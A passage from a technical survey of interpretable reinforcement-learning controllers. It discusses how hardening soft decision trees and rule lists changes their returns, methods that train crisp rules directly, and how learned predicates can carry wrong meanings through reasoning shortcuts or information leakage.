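Hardening also stops the tree from blending its leaves. If the first test of the cooling tree holds to degree 0.25 and the second to degree 0.75, the soft tree sets about 19.7°C, a value that appears in none of its rules, while the hardened tree sets 15°C.

When the actions are discrete, such as "left" and "right", the loss of blending can reverse the decision. Suppose the first test leads to "right" if true and to a second test if false. The second test leads to "left" if true and "right" if false. If the first test holds to degree 0.45 and the second to degree 0.6, the soft tree gives "right" a probability of 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.67. In the crisp tree, the first test is false and the second is true, so the action is "left".

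Such errors can compound in a controller, because one wrong action can lead to a state that the soft controller seldom visited. Training did little to shape the tests for such states, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too.

### What the conversion cost

Silva and colleagues measured returns before and after hardening on four tasks. In cart pole, the controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and the maximum return is 500. In lunar lander, it fires engines to land a craft. In the wildfire task, it sends two drones after two spreading fires and is penalized for their distance from the fires. In the last task, a small StarCraft II video game scenario, it directs three units to find and attack enemies. A rule list is a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action.

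| Controller | Cart pole | Lunar lander | Wildfire | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Hardened tree | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| Hardened rule list | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary tree fitted to the best model's actions | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

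The hardened tree is almost perfect on cart pole but fails on lunar lander, where it scores −88 against 87.7 for the best neural network. The rule list for StarCraft II had the best return of any controller on that task before hardening, and lost nearly all of it afterward. Silva and colleagues describe their hardened trees as competitive with the best neural network on both cart pole and lunar lander, but this is true only of cart pole. They also report a threefold improvement over the ordinary tree on lunar lander, but both returns are negative, so the ratio means little. The hardened trees did beat the ordinary ones on every task.

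Size explains part of the pattern. The best soft tree for cart pole had two leaves and one test, whereas the best one for lunar lander had 32 leaves and 31 tests, and hardening could damage any of those tests. But the wildfire tree also had 32 leaves and lost little. Its inputs included true-or-false flags for which fire was nearer, and the fires always spread in the same direction, so tests of single inputs probably suited the task. Each test in the StarCraft II list could weigh 37 inputs before hardening but only one afterward.

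The full lunar lander rule list contains many rules that can never apply, because earlier rules cover every state that would otherwise reach them. In the soft list, those rules still contributed to each action.

Even the good result on cart pole does not hold everywhere. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) hardens soft trees in the same way and compares them with SYMPOL, the paper's own method, which trains crisp trees from the start.

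| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | SYMPOL | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 128 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −80 | −72 |
| Lunar lander | −124 | −221 | −57 | 241 |
| Mountain car | −4 | −10 | 94 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1343 | −323 | −191 |

In Marton and colleagues' experiments, hardening cut the cart pole return from 500 to 128. One likely reason for the difference is that Silva and colleagues searched over tree sizes and reported the best agents, and hardening can do little damage to a tree with a single test. Marton and colleagues tuned for the return of the soft trees, so the tuning did not favor trees that would still perform well after hardening. They also report the loss as Cohen's d, the difference between two means in standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large. It was 3.1 for hardened trees. Small trees that imitated a trained neural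 network did no better, with a d of 3.4 at depth five.

### The cooling house again

Graf and Emami compared three controllers for the simulated house. The hand-written rules used two inputs, the soft tree four, and an ordinary neural network 26. Graf and Emami tuned or trained all three on June weather, then ran them unchanged in other months. Overall, the hand-written rules were cheapest, despite poor results in cool weather. The neural network did no better than the tree.

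They trained the tree from both a "cold" start, which used random numbers, and a "warm" start, which set the weights and thresholds so that the tree reproduced the three hand-written rules almost exactly. After training, the warm-started trees matched the rules' cost in June, though not in every run. They also mostly stayed close enough to the rules for hardening them Silva's way to make sense, while the cold-started trees did not.

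This is weaker support for learned rules than it may seem. A warm-started tree that can still be read as the three rules is readable because people wrote those rules, and a tree that moves far enough to learn something new may become unreadable. The real test is whether training finds readable rules from a cold start, and it did not. Graf and Emami attribute much of this failure to the optimiser, because gradient descent from random samples works well on smooth problems and a stack of steep sigmoids is nearly discontinuous. They also suspect that the hand-written rules performed best only because the problem was simple enough for a person to solve by hand.

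### Why the logical networks came out crisp

Graf and Emami had more success with logical neural networks, whose weights almost always ended at 0 or 1. In one experiment, the program had to learn what a switch does. The switch turns on the heating, so it has an effect only when the house is cold. The program was given two predicates, "cold" and the irrelevant "red", and pulled the switch in all four combinations. Training reduced the template "cold AND red" to "cold", and the learned effect was "not cold". A classical planning program could then use this rule to decide when to pull the switch.

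The four cases form a complete truth table, and every entry is strictly true or false. As with "cold AND rainy", weights of 1 and 0 fit such data perfectly, so moving the weights all the way to those values reduces the training error.

The second experiment trained the rule on a cooling simulation instead of a truth table. The temperature falls by one unit per step when the air conditioner is on and rises by 0.1 when it is off, and the controller is penalized for the cost of power and for discomfort. Graf and Emami wrote the simulation so that gradients could pass through every step of an episode, from the total penalty back to the rule's weights. The template joined two AND conditions with OR, and one of these conditions was made of random truth values. Training arrived at "hot AND power cheap". The best controller for this small problem is a crisp rule that the template could express.

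The weights reached 0 and 1 in tasks that had a crisp answer and data that clearly supported it. Graf and Emami make a similar point, and they can imagine tasks whose best weights lie between 0 and 1. Their comparison with trees is also uneven, because the trees were trained on a harder problem, using a realistic house simulator that does not provide gradients. Training a soft tree on the small cooling problem would show how much of the difference comes from the logical architecture.

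### Sharpening and penalties during training

Graf and Emami also built a remedy into the small cooling problem. They started with a very smooth sigmoid and made it steeper after each episode, so that early training had usable gradients and the final rule was a sharp choice. The method is easy to add, but someone has to choose how quickly the sigmoid steepens. If it sharpens too early, training stalls with the wrong thresholds.

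Sharpening removes the blending, but the node still tests a weighted sum. If the steepness of the node with weights 0.6 and 0.5 rises from 4 to 100, its output for (0.2, 0.9) goes from 0.75 to almost 1, but dropping the second input still makes the condition false.

One way to remove the sums is to add a penalty to the training objective for spreading weight over several inputs. Graf and Emami tried several such penalties and report mixed success. Their example is |w|ₚ + (|w|₁ − 1), where |w|₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and |w|ₚ, for a large p, is close to the largest of them. Minimising this expression as written would favour spread-out or zero weights, since it equals 1 for the weights (1, 0), about 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5) and −1 when all weights are zero. Rewarding a large |w|ₚ and penalising any difference between |w|₁ and 1 would do what they describe. They offer the formula only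 as a sketch, so their experiments may have used another form. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) also uses a penalty that encourages a few inputs to dominate each test.

Another kind of penalty acts on the structure of the program. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) starts from an earlier method, π-PRL, in which a program is either an action or a statement of the form "if condition, then action, otherwise another program". Such a program is a rule list, and its length is learned in training. The soft version mixes the actions from all possible lengths, with a weight for each length. Hardening keeps only the length with the largest weight.

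Hu and colleagues add the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ p log p, to the training objective. It is 0 when one program has the whole share and grows as the shares even out. With natural logarithms, shares of 0.7 and 0.3 have an entropy of 0.61, and hardening discards 30% of the mixture. Shares of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.056, and hardening discards 1%. In general the discarded share is at most 1 − e^(−H), so a low entropy guarantees that little is left to discard. The resulting drop in return is at most

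Δ × (discarded share) / (1 − discount factor),

where Δ bounds the difference in value between the kept and discarded parts. With a discount factor of 0.99, the division multiplies the rest by 100, so even a share of 1% could matter.

In a simulated task where a two-legged robot has to clear hurdles, π-PRL's return fell from 250 to −849 after hardening, and further training of the crisp program raised it only to −444. DiPRL reached 724. In a maze task for a four-legged robot, π-PRL's return fell from 363 to −506 after hardening and rose to −224 with further training. DiPRL reached 220, far better than the hardened program but well below the soft one. All these returns are averages over three runs, some with a very wide spread.

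If the penalty is too weak, useful behavior stays spread over several programs and hardening removes some of it. If it is too strong, training settles on a poor program before exploring the alternatives. No fixed strength worked on every task, so Hu and colleagues let the program adjust the strength during training.

Their bound covers the discarded programs but not the conditions inside the program that remains, whose sigmoids also turn into hard thresholds. And they avoid the most damaging of Silva's steps by leaving it out, since a condition may remain a weighted sum. Their program for cart pole has a single rule:

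```
if −0.16 − 0.31·position − 2.1·velocity − 6.6·angle − 2.3·angular velocity > 0
    then left, otherwise right
```

It scores the full 500. It is crisp, and anyone with a calculator can simulate it, but its condition has no ordinary name, so the program fails Lipton's test of decomposability. Hu and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find such programs easier to understand and list this as future work.

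*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) makes a similar trade-off, using a network that is exactly equivalent to a crisp tree whose tests use weighted sums. On lunar lander, its tree needs 32 leaves, while a tree distilled from a neural network needs more than 1,300 for a comparable return. The paper also reports that the method tied for first place on cart pole, but Hu and colleagues got only 327 out of 500 with its default settings, so the method may depend heavily on its settings.

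### Training crisp rules from the start

SYMPOL never produces a soft tree. When the controller acts, each node uses one input and rounds its sigmoid to 0 or 1. When the program computes slopes, it pretends that the rounding did not happen and uses the slope of the sigmoid. This trick is known as a straight-through estimator. One can write the output as

soft + (hard − soft),

and tell the program to treat the bracket as a constant. If the soft value is 0.75 and the hard value is 1, the output is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, but its slope is the slope at 0.75.

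There is then nothing to harden after training, and Cohen's d between the trained and the final controller was −0.02. Training is harder, though, because the slope belongs to a function that the controller does not use, so a step that looks like an improvement may not be one. Trees are also unstable, because a change to the top test can send many states down different paths at once. Marton and colleagues counter this by collecting increasing amounts of experience between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount, and by averaging slopes over larger batches.

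Marton and colleagues' claim of no "information loss" is correct in the sense they give it, which is that the crisp tree loses nothing after training. But the tree can still learn less than a neural network during training. On lunar lander, SYMPOL's return was −57 and the network's was 241. On cart pole and mountain car the difference is negligible, so the gap depends on the task. Marton and colleagues think trees suit tasks with distinct categories better than tasks governed by physics.

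DTPO, the method in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, does without slopes inside the tree. It begins with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, and then repeats a cycle:

1. Run the controller for 10,000 steps.
2. For each visited state, compute how the action probabilities should change to raise the return.
3. Fit a new tree to the changed probabilities with a standard tree-fitting program.
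4. Keep the new tree if it scores better on the training objective.

The leaves still hold probabilities, so one rounding step remains. Every ten cycles the program rounds a copy of the tree and tests it, and at the end it outputs the rounded tree with the highest return. Selecting the tree by its return after rounding is a simple safeguard that any of the other methods could use.

With at most 16 leaves, DTPO scored 494 on cart pole, level with a neural network. On a version of pendulum with two actions, it scored −628, compared with −149 for the network and −207 for a distilled tree. It also needs a lot of experience, about 15 million steps in all, because each new tree has to relearn the old tree's behavior from one batch. The tree-fitting program chooses one test at a time, and *SPOT* (2025) notes that such greedy methods can perform arbitrarily badly in some cases.

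Work on logic gate networks gives the clearest evidence on why soft choices fail to settle on one option. These networks classify images rather than control anything, but they have the same problem. Each unit takes two true-or-false inputs and has to become one of the 16 possible gates, such as AND or OR. In the ordinary soft version, a unit computes a weighted average of all 16 gates' outputs, and hardening keeps only the gate with the largest weight. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) found that in about half the units, no gate clearly outweighed the others after training.

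Their remedy is to sample gates during training. Each training step adds random noise to the 16 scores, uses only the gate with the highest result, and computes slopes from a soft version of that choice (the "straight-through" method). A gate whose score is slightly higher than another's is therefore chosen only slightly more often, so training has to find settings that work with either. This reduced the gap between soft and hardened accuracy by 98%, left no units unsettled, and made training 4.5 times faster. The noise temperature has to be chosen well, and the straight-through method slows learning slightly. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) also uses hard choices whenever the network computes an output, so the trained circuit and the final circuit are identical.

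The network of Yousefi and colleagues had 12 layers of 256,000 gates, about three million in total. Each gate is a textbook logic operation, but closing the gap between the trained network and its crisp version still leaves too many gates for anyone to read.

*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) questions the practice of keeping the largest weight. Its method fixes gates one at a time during the conversion, choosing when to fix each one by the predicted effect on the task. The same idea would help with the node that had weights of 0.6 and 0.5. One could harden it both ways, run the controller with each version, and keep the one that performs better.

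### Conversion to a logic program

*Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) trains a network with a layer of AND-like units followed by a layer of OR-like units, then translates it into a logic program. Truth values run from −1 (false) to 1 (true). Each unit adds its weighted inputs and a bias, then squeezes the result into that range. The bias depends on the weights. With two weights of 6, it is −6 for AND and +6 for OR. For AND, two true inputs give 12 − 6 = 6, which is true, while one true and one false input give 0 − 6 = −6, which is false. For OR, one true input is enough, since 0 + 6 = 6.

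During training, extra penalties push the units towards −1 or 1 and the weights of the OR layer towards −6 or 6. After training, the program removes every connection it can without changing what the controller does, or without changing any action's probability by more than a set tolerance. It then replaces the remaining weights with −6, 0 or 6, prunes again, and writes each unit as a rule. If the best behavior is partly random, the OR layer keeps its weights and the rules include probabilities. For example, in a corridor where the controller can see only the walls beside it, one learned rule is to go left with probability 0.58 and right with probability 0.42 when there are no walls.

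Rounding the weights is the weak point of the conversion. In one failed conversion, the unit for action 3 combined three conditions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In a state where only the second condition was true, its small weight could not outweigh the other two, so the sum was about −1.3 and action 3 stayed off. After the conversion all three weights were 6, so any one true condition was enough to switch action 3 on. In that same state, the program then selected both action 1 and action 3, when it needed to select only one.

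Losses of this kind appeared in several tasks. In blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.2% to 40.8%, and the controller departed from a reference strategy in 28% of states, up from 20%. In a taxi task with 300 possible starting states, the converted controllers failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of them. The model could not be trained directly on that task, so Baugh and colleagues distilled it from a neural network. In a corridor with doors, 6 of 32 training runs never learned to finish, which Baugh and colleagues link to the extra penalties. Of the other 26 runs, 25 became logic programs that solved the task in the minimum number of steps.

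When the conversion works, it gives an unusually strong guarantee. Baugh and colleagues prove that a network whose weights have all been rounded to −6, 0 or 6 has the same truth values as its logic program for every input. The translation runs in both directions, so a person can edit the program and load it back into the network. The proof does not cover the rounding itself, where the damage occurs, or predicates that the network invents from raw observations.

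### Would branch-and-bound do better?

Graf and Emami compare hardening with integer programming, where the same difficulty arises and mathematicians have a sound method for handling it. Suppose a van can carry 10 kg. Item A weighs 6 kg and is worth 9, item B weighs 5 kg and is worth 7, and item C weighs 5 kg and is worth 6.5. If items can be cut, the best load is all of A and 80% of B, worth 14.6. Rounding B up overloads the van, and rounding it down leaves only A, worth 9. The best load of whole items is B and C, worth 13.5, which leaves out A, the item that looked best when items could be cut.

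Branch-and-bound finds this load by using the relaxed problem only to set upper limits. No whole load can be worth more than 14.6, because the relaxed problem also allows every whole load. The method splits the problem into cases, such as "with A" and "without A", and computes a limit for each. It discards any case whose limit is no higher than the value of the best whole load found so far, and stops when no cases are left.

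Part of this carries over to trees. A soft tree with one input per node and very steep sigmoids behaves almost exactly like a crisp tree, so the best soft tree should be at least about as good as the best crisp tree of the same shape. But a soft tree's return is a valid upper limit only if that tree is the best solution to the relaxed problem. Finding the best solution is easy with cut-up items, but gradient descent on a soft tree may stop at a mediocre one, whose return is not a valid limit. In Hu and colleagues' results on the hurdle task, the soft program of π-PRL had a return of 250, while a crisp program from the same family reached 724. A search that used 250 as its limit would have discarded the better program. Simulated returns are also noisy, and each case would need its own training run. With four inputs and 31 tests, there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ ways to assign inputs to tests, even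 before choosing any thresholds.

The analogy works better for small problems with known rules. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* mentions an exact method that finds the best tree of a given size, but it needs a finite list of states and the probability of every transition between them. A house simulator doesn't provide these, but the simplest cooling controllers can be compared without them. If the only conditions are "dear now" and "dear soon", there are four cases, and with three possible setpoints for each case there are 3⁴ = 81 crisp controllers. A computer can simulate June with each of them.

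Branch-and-bound's practice of scoring crisp candidates during the search is worth keeping. DTPO does this by testing rounded trees every ten cycles. This doesn't prove that the result is the best, but it shows any loss from rounding before training ends.

### Which model is running?

A report on a learned controller may give the return of the soft model but print the rules of the crisp one, so that the performance and the readability belong to different controllers. The soft lunar lander tree of Silva and colleagues returned 97.9, but the crisp tree, which is the readable one, did not perform as well. They avoid the confusion by listing both returns, and they gave the crisp policies to the participants in their user study.

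We therefore first need to establish which model chooses the actions in use. If the crisp model does, the printed rules are the controller, even if the conversion greatly reduced the return. Marton and colleagues argue that after a large information loss "we cannot ensure that we are actually interpreting the policy". This is right only if the original network still chooses the actions. If a hardened tree has replaced the network, the loss may only mean that the tree is a bad controller. The relevant return is that of the crisp rules, measured after the last conversion step.

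If a soft model is running, the printed rules are an approximation whose accuracy needs to be measured. The basic measure is action agreement, the share of states in which the model and the rules choose the same action. The states should come from the running model's logs, since random states may include many that never occur. For setpoints, the size of the difference also matters, because 19.7°C and 15°C lead to very different bills. High agreement is not enough, so the comparison should also include returns and the worst episodes. The converted taxi controllers, for example, completed the task from almost 99% of the starting states but never from the rest.

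There can be good reasons to run one form of a controller and print another. Baugh and colleagues found that probabilistic logic programs ran too slowly to test in full, so they tested the converted network instead, after checking that its action probabilities matched the program's to three decimal places. Printed rules may also omit branches that can never apply, which is harmless, or round numbers, which can change the controller's actions. If the running threshold is 1.46 and the printed one is 1.5, the two versions produce different actions whenever the price is between those values. The most direct check is to type the rules into a new program exactly as printed, run it on the logged states, and examine every case where its action differs from the logged one.

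## Checking that the named conditions mean what they say

A new program can run the printed cooling rules on logged data because it can compute whether a price is above 1.5. To run a rule such as "if a pedestrian is ahead, stop", it would need a detector that turns camera images into "true" or "false". If it uses the original controller's detector, it will repeat that detector's mistakes. The rule may be short, crisp and exactly the one that runs, while its word "pedestrian" stands for something else. Symbol grounding is the task of tying a symbol to the right things in the world.

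### Conditions with a written definition

Predicates are easiest to check when somebody defined them by hand. For their experiment with the unknown switch, Graf and Emami wrote a small vocabulary that ties each word to a variable in the house simulator. "Cold" is true when the indoor temperature is below a value the programmer chose. The action "turn heat on" means setting the heater's load fraction to 1.

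A reader can look up such a definition, which matters even for plain words. The definition of "cold" tests the indoor temperature, so "cold" is false on a freezing day in a well-heated house. Without the definition, a reader could easily take the learned rule about the switch to be about the weather, because Graf and Emami introduce "cold" as a characteristic of a day.

The drawback is that someone has to write every definition. Graf and Emami call the mapping from raw simulation data to predicates non-trivial, and they would prefer a program to learn it along with the controller. A hand-written vocabulary also limits the rules, since no rule can use humidity unless someone has defined a predicate for it. Even a well-written definition depends on accurate sensor readings. The simulator gives the exact indoor temperature, but in a real house a thermometer in direct sunlight could make "cold"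 false while the bedroom is freezing.

Nobody can define "pedestrian" as a formula over pixel values, so designers train a neural network to output whether one is present and pass the result to the rules. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026) that the training labels usually give only the correct final output, because labeling every condition in every image is expensive. A network can therefore learn the wrong meaning for a condition if that meaning still produces the right final output.

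### Two tanks, four correct actions

Suppose a controller watches two tanks through cameras and opens a valve when exactly one of them is full. The rule is fixed, and the training data give the right action for pictures of all four combinations of full and empty. After training, both detectors are inverted, so each reports "full" when its tank is empty.

| Tank A | Tank B | "A is full" | "B is full" | Valve | Correct valve |
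|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | full | false | false | closed | closed |
| full | empty | false | true | open | open |
| empty | full | true | false | open | open |
| empty | empty | true | true | closed | closed |

The controller sets the valve correctly in every row, but all eight readings are wrong. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the controller makes no error that training could correct. The explanation it gives for opening the valve in the second row is "B is full and A is not", when in fact A is full and B is not.

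Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. Let g be the list of true values of the conditions, α(g) the list that the detectors report, and β the rules. The detectors have taken a shortcut if

- α(g) differs from g for at least one combination g, and
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The first line also covers detectors that fail only on combinations missing from the training data. In the terms of Barbiero and colleagues' commuting diagram, the translation between the model's words and the reader's is unsound.

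Marconato and colleagues give a driving example in which the car must stop if it meets a pedestrian or a red light. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops at the right moments, but it explains the stop by a red light that isn't there. If the same detectors were used in an ambulance, with an added rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, it would drive on with people in the road. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops when "pedestrian" is true would not protect these pedestrians, because the proof is only about the detector's output.

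### Counting the possible wrong meanings

We can count the shortcuts before training because the definition involves only the rules, the combinations in the data and the maps that the detectors could learn. If one network takes both tanks as input, it can output any of four pairs of readings in each of the four situations, which makes 4⁴ = 256 maps. The valve stays correct as long as each situation maps to a pair of readings that requires the same action as the true pair. There are two such pairs for each situation, so 2⁴ = 16 maps keep the valve correct. One is the intended map and the other 15 are shortcuts. In general, an action that M combinations share multiplies the number of such maps by M^M.

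Giving each tank its own detector removes most of these shortcuts. A detector that receives only the picture of its own tank can be right, inverted, always true or always false. Of the 16 ways to pair two such detectors, only two always give the correct action. Either both detectors are right, or both are inverted, which is the one remaining shortcut.

The rules matter just as much. If the two conditions in the cooling rules, "dear now" and "dear soon", came from separate learned detectors trained to reproduce the correct setpoints, there would be no shortcut. Only one combination of conditions leads to 20°C and only one to 15°C, which is enough to determine both detectors. A single network for both conditions would leave three shortcuts, all of which misreport "dear soon" when power is already dear and the condition does not affect the setpoint.

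Gaps in the training data add further shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues use a task in which a network reads two handwritten digits and the only label is their sum. If the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can get both sums right by reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules this out. The network must then read 5 correctly to get 5 + 5 = 10, which fixes 4 through 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 through 5 + 3 = 8, and 3 + 2 = 5 then fixes 2.

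The number of maps grows rapidly for larger tasks. The tool countrss turns the problem into one long logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has, assuming that separate detectors handle separate objects. A designer can use this count to see what the task permits, but not what a particular network has learned. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications, though researchers have found many in benchmarks.

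These counts are for given rules, but most of the controllers discussed so far learn their rules, which leaves more room for error. If only tank A's detector is inverted, the learned rule "open the valve when the two readings agree" is correct in all four situations. With separate detectors, learning the rule raises the number of wrong solutions from one to three. Marconato and colleagues call these solutions joint reasoning shortcuts and warn that they can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Labels for the conditions help, but the learned rules can still be wrong.

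### What removes them

The most direct remedy is to label some of the conditions. In the tank example with separate detectors and a fixed rule, one picture labeled "tank A is full" could be enough. It rules out the inverted detector for A, and tank B's detector must then be right too, because inverting it alone would give wrong actions. This works only if the detector treats all pictures of a full tank alike. A flexible network that receives the whole scene can fit the labeled combinations and still get the others wrong, so in the worst case it needs labels for every combination. Other AI models could supply the labels cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues cite findings from 2025 that such models misjudged some basic visual concepts.

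Another remedy is to train the same detectors on a second task. If they also control an alarm that should sound when both tanks are full, the inverted pair would sound it when both are empty, and training would correct them. How much a second task helps is easy to misjudge. For the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, Marconato and colleagues suggest training on the products too, and write that only the intended reading then survives. But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 also gets both sums and both products right, so it is safer to count the readings that still fit.

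Limits on the architecture, such as separate detectors, need no labels, but they require a way to divide the input into objects, which is easy for two tanks and hard for a street scene. Other remedies without labels have narrower effects. For example, a designer can require the network to rebuild the picture from its readings. This prevents it from giving the same reading for full and empty tanks, but not from swapping the two, because swapped readings contain just as much information as correct ones.

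#### One labeled example per concept

Prototypes make better use of a few labels. The network turns each image into a point in space, and the prototype of a concept is the average of the points for its labeled examples. The probability that a new image shows a concept is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance from the image's point to the concept's prototype. If the squared distances to "full" and "empty" are 1 and 3, the probability of "full" is 0.88. The network is still trained on the final outputs, but training now also moves each image's point towards the prototypes it resembles.

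*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports raising the F1 score for concepts from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on a task with geometric shapes, with one labeled example per concept. F1 measures accuracy, counting both misses and false alarms.

In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) kept the prototypes but replaced a training objective that designers had to rewrite for each task. Their method, Soft-PNet, stores solutions that satisfy the rules and trains the network towards those that best match the prototypes. They tested it on sums of two digits and on small Sudoku boards of handwritten digits, where the only label is whether the board is valid. For the sums, they trained on pairs of two even or two odd digits and tested on pairs with one of each.

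| Method | Digits in sums | Sums | Digits on boards | Boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for valid solutions, no prototypes | 27% | 5% | 32% | 76% |
| Prototypes with a task-specific objective | 85% | 74% | 99% | 91% |
| Soft-PNet | 96% | 93% | 99% | 90% |

In the first row, the network judged three quarters of the boards correctly while misreading two thirds of the digits, so the final output can reveal little about whether the network reads digits correctly. This can happen in Sudoku because a valid board stays valid if all the 1s become 2s and all the 2s become 1s. The same is true of all 23 wrong ways to rename the four digits.

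In the second row, accuracy on digits in sums varied by about 17 percentage points between runs, which Galván-López and colleagues attribute to some runs learning shortcuts. One labeled example therefore lowers the risk of shortcuts but doesn't remove it. Prototypes also assume that images of the same concept lie close together, which is plausible for handwritten digits. In a comparison by Marconato and colleagues, neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels removed every shortcut on a driving benchmark with real street scenes.

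### Controllers that start from perfect symbols

Marconato and colleagues report that most work on neurosymbolic reinforcement learning avoids the problem, because the environment gives the controller symbolic observations. A game might supply a list of objects with their types and positions. The published rules therefore depend on perfect object detection, and any claim that people can read them applies to the game's internal data. Anyone who later connects the controller to a camera has to check the meaning of every predicate again.

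A few projects start from images. Badreddine and Spranger (2019) trained an agent to collect shapes on a small grid. They cut the picture into 25 patches, one per cell, and used a pretrained shape detector. This setup prevented shortcuts, but it depends on a world that divides neatly into cells.

Umili and colleagues (2024) instead trained the detectors from reward during the task. In one example, the agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem before it goes to a door, and must always avoid lava. It may collect the two items in either order, so the reward is the same if the detectors swap "gem" and "pickaxe". They wrote a fast algorithm to count such shortcuts and found extremely many in commonly used task formulas. The swaps did not reduce performance within a single task, so a high return is not evidence that the detectors are named correctly. A new task that requires only the gem would expose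 the swap.

### Correct readings that carry extra information

A predicate can also be right every time and still mislead. The problem is best known from concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts from the input and then compute the output from those concepts alone. Designers often train both stages together, minimizing

λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the output),

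where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The concept values are usually soft numbers, and these have room for more than a yes or a no.

Suppose the valve should now open when at least one tank is full. The detector for tank A returns 0.9 when A is full, 0.4 when A is empty but B is full, and 0.1 when both are empty. With a cutoff of 0.5, it correctly reports whether A is full in all four situations. But a second stage that opens the valve whenever the detector's output is above 0.25 also gets every action right. This controller uses only the output of A's detector, although the printed rule is "A is full or B is full".

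The difference appears when somebody intervenes. When A is empty and B is full, an operator might replace the 0.4 with 0, the true value for an empty tank. The valve should stay open because B is full, but it closes.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this information leakage, meaning that the learned values encode information from outside the named concepts. It cites Margeloiu et al. (2021) and Mahinpei et al. (2021) for the point that leakage makes a model harder to interpret and correct. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helped predict "male".

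Leakage often begins when a model lacks a concept it needs. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as the grade of the tumor. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that, so it may learn to encode signs of spread in the value for "grade". If it does, a doctor who corrects the grade also overwrites those signs, which changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. Adding a concept for spread would remove the incentive to encode it in the grade.

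#### Measuring the leak

Parisini and colleagues measure how much more a learned concept reveals about the output than the true concept does. For a true concept c, its learned value ĉ and the output y, their concepts-task leakage score is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)).

H(y), the entropy of the output, measures how uncertain the output is. I(c, y), the mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty disappears once c is known. If the four tank situations are equally common, knowing the true state of tank A removes 38% of the uncertainty about the valve. Knowing the leaky detector's output removes all of it, so the detector's score is the difference, 0.62. A second score measures how much information the concepts carry about each other.

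Their experiments show why accuracy is not enough. They compared pairs of models with nearly identical scores. In each model, they replaced every concept with its true value and measured how far accuracy then fell short of that of a second stage trained on true concepts. In one pair, both models got about 99% of concepts and outputs right, but their shortfalls were 0 and 30 percentage points. In another closely matched pair, the shortfalls were 0 and 67 points. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

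Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Parisini and colleagues found essentially no leakage in models whose detectors were trained separately from the second stage and passed it only 0 or 1. Hardening can greatly reduce a controller's return, but it has a clear benefit here.

A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, in one training run each. ECBM scores so low because it predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts don't have to carry extra information, but they also explain nothing about the output.

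These quantities are difficult to estimate from data. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that a similar measure depended on the number of features and concepts, and that its stability varied with the classifier used to estimate it. They tested it mainly on synthetic data.

### Four checks, in order

**Accuracy against labels.** Someone labels a sample of states from the controller's own runs and compares each predicate's output with the labels. The inverted tank detectors would score 0%. Misses and false alarms need to be counted separately, because a detector that never reports a pedestrian is 99% accurate if pedestrians appear in 1% of the images. Small errors also add up when a rule uses many predicates. If a network reads each digit with 98.6% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all 16 digits of a small Sudoku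 board right only 80% of the time. Even perfect accuracy does not rule out leakage, as the 0.4 for an empty tank shows.

**Confusion between predicates.** A table comparing true combinations of conditions with reported ones shows which conditions the detectors mix up. Concept collapse summarizes this table as the share of possible combinations that the detectors never report. It is 0.5 for a network that reports only two of the four tank combinations, but 0 for the inverted detectors, because they use all four. Since this summary misses the inversion, it is better to read the whole table. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses another summary, purity, which compares how well the best and second-best predictors match each true concept. A small gap means no single predictor stands for that concept.

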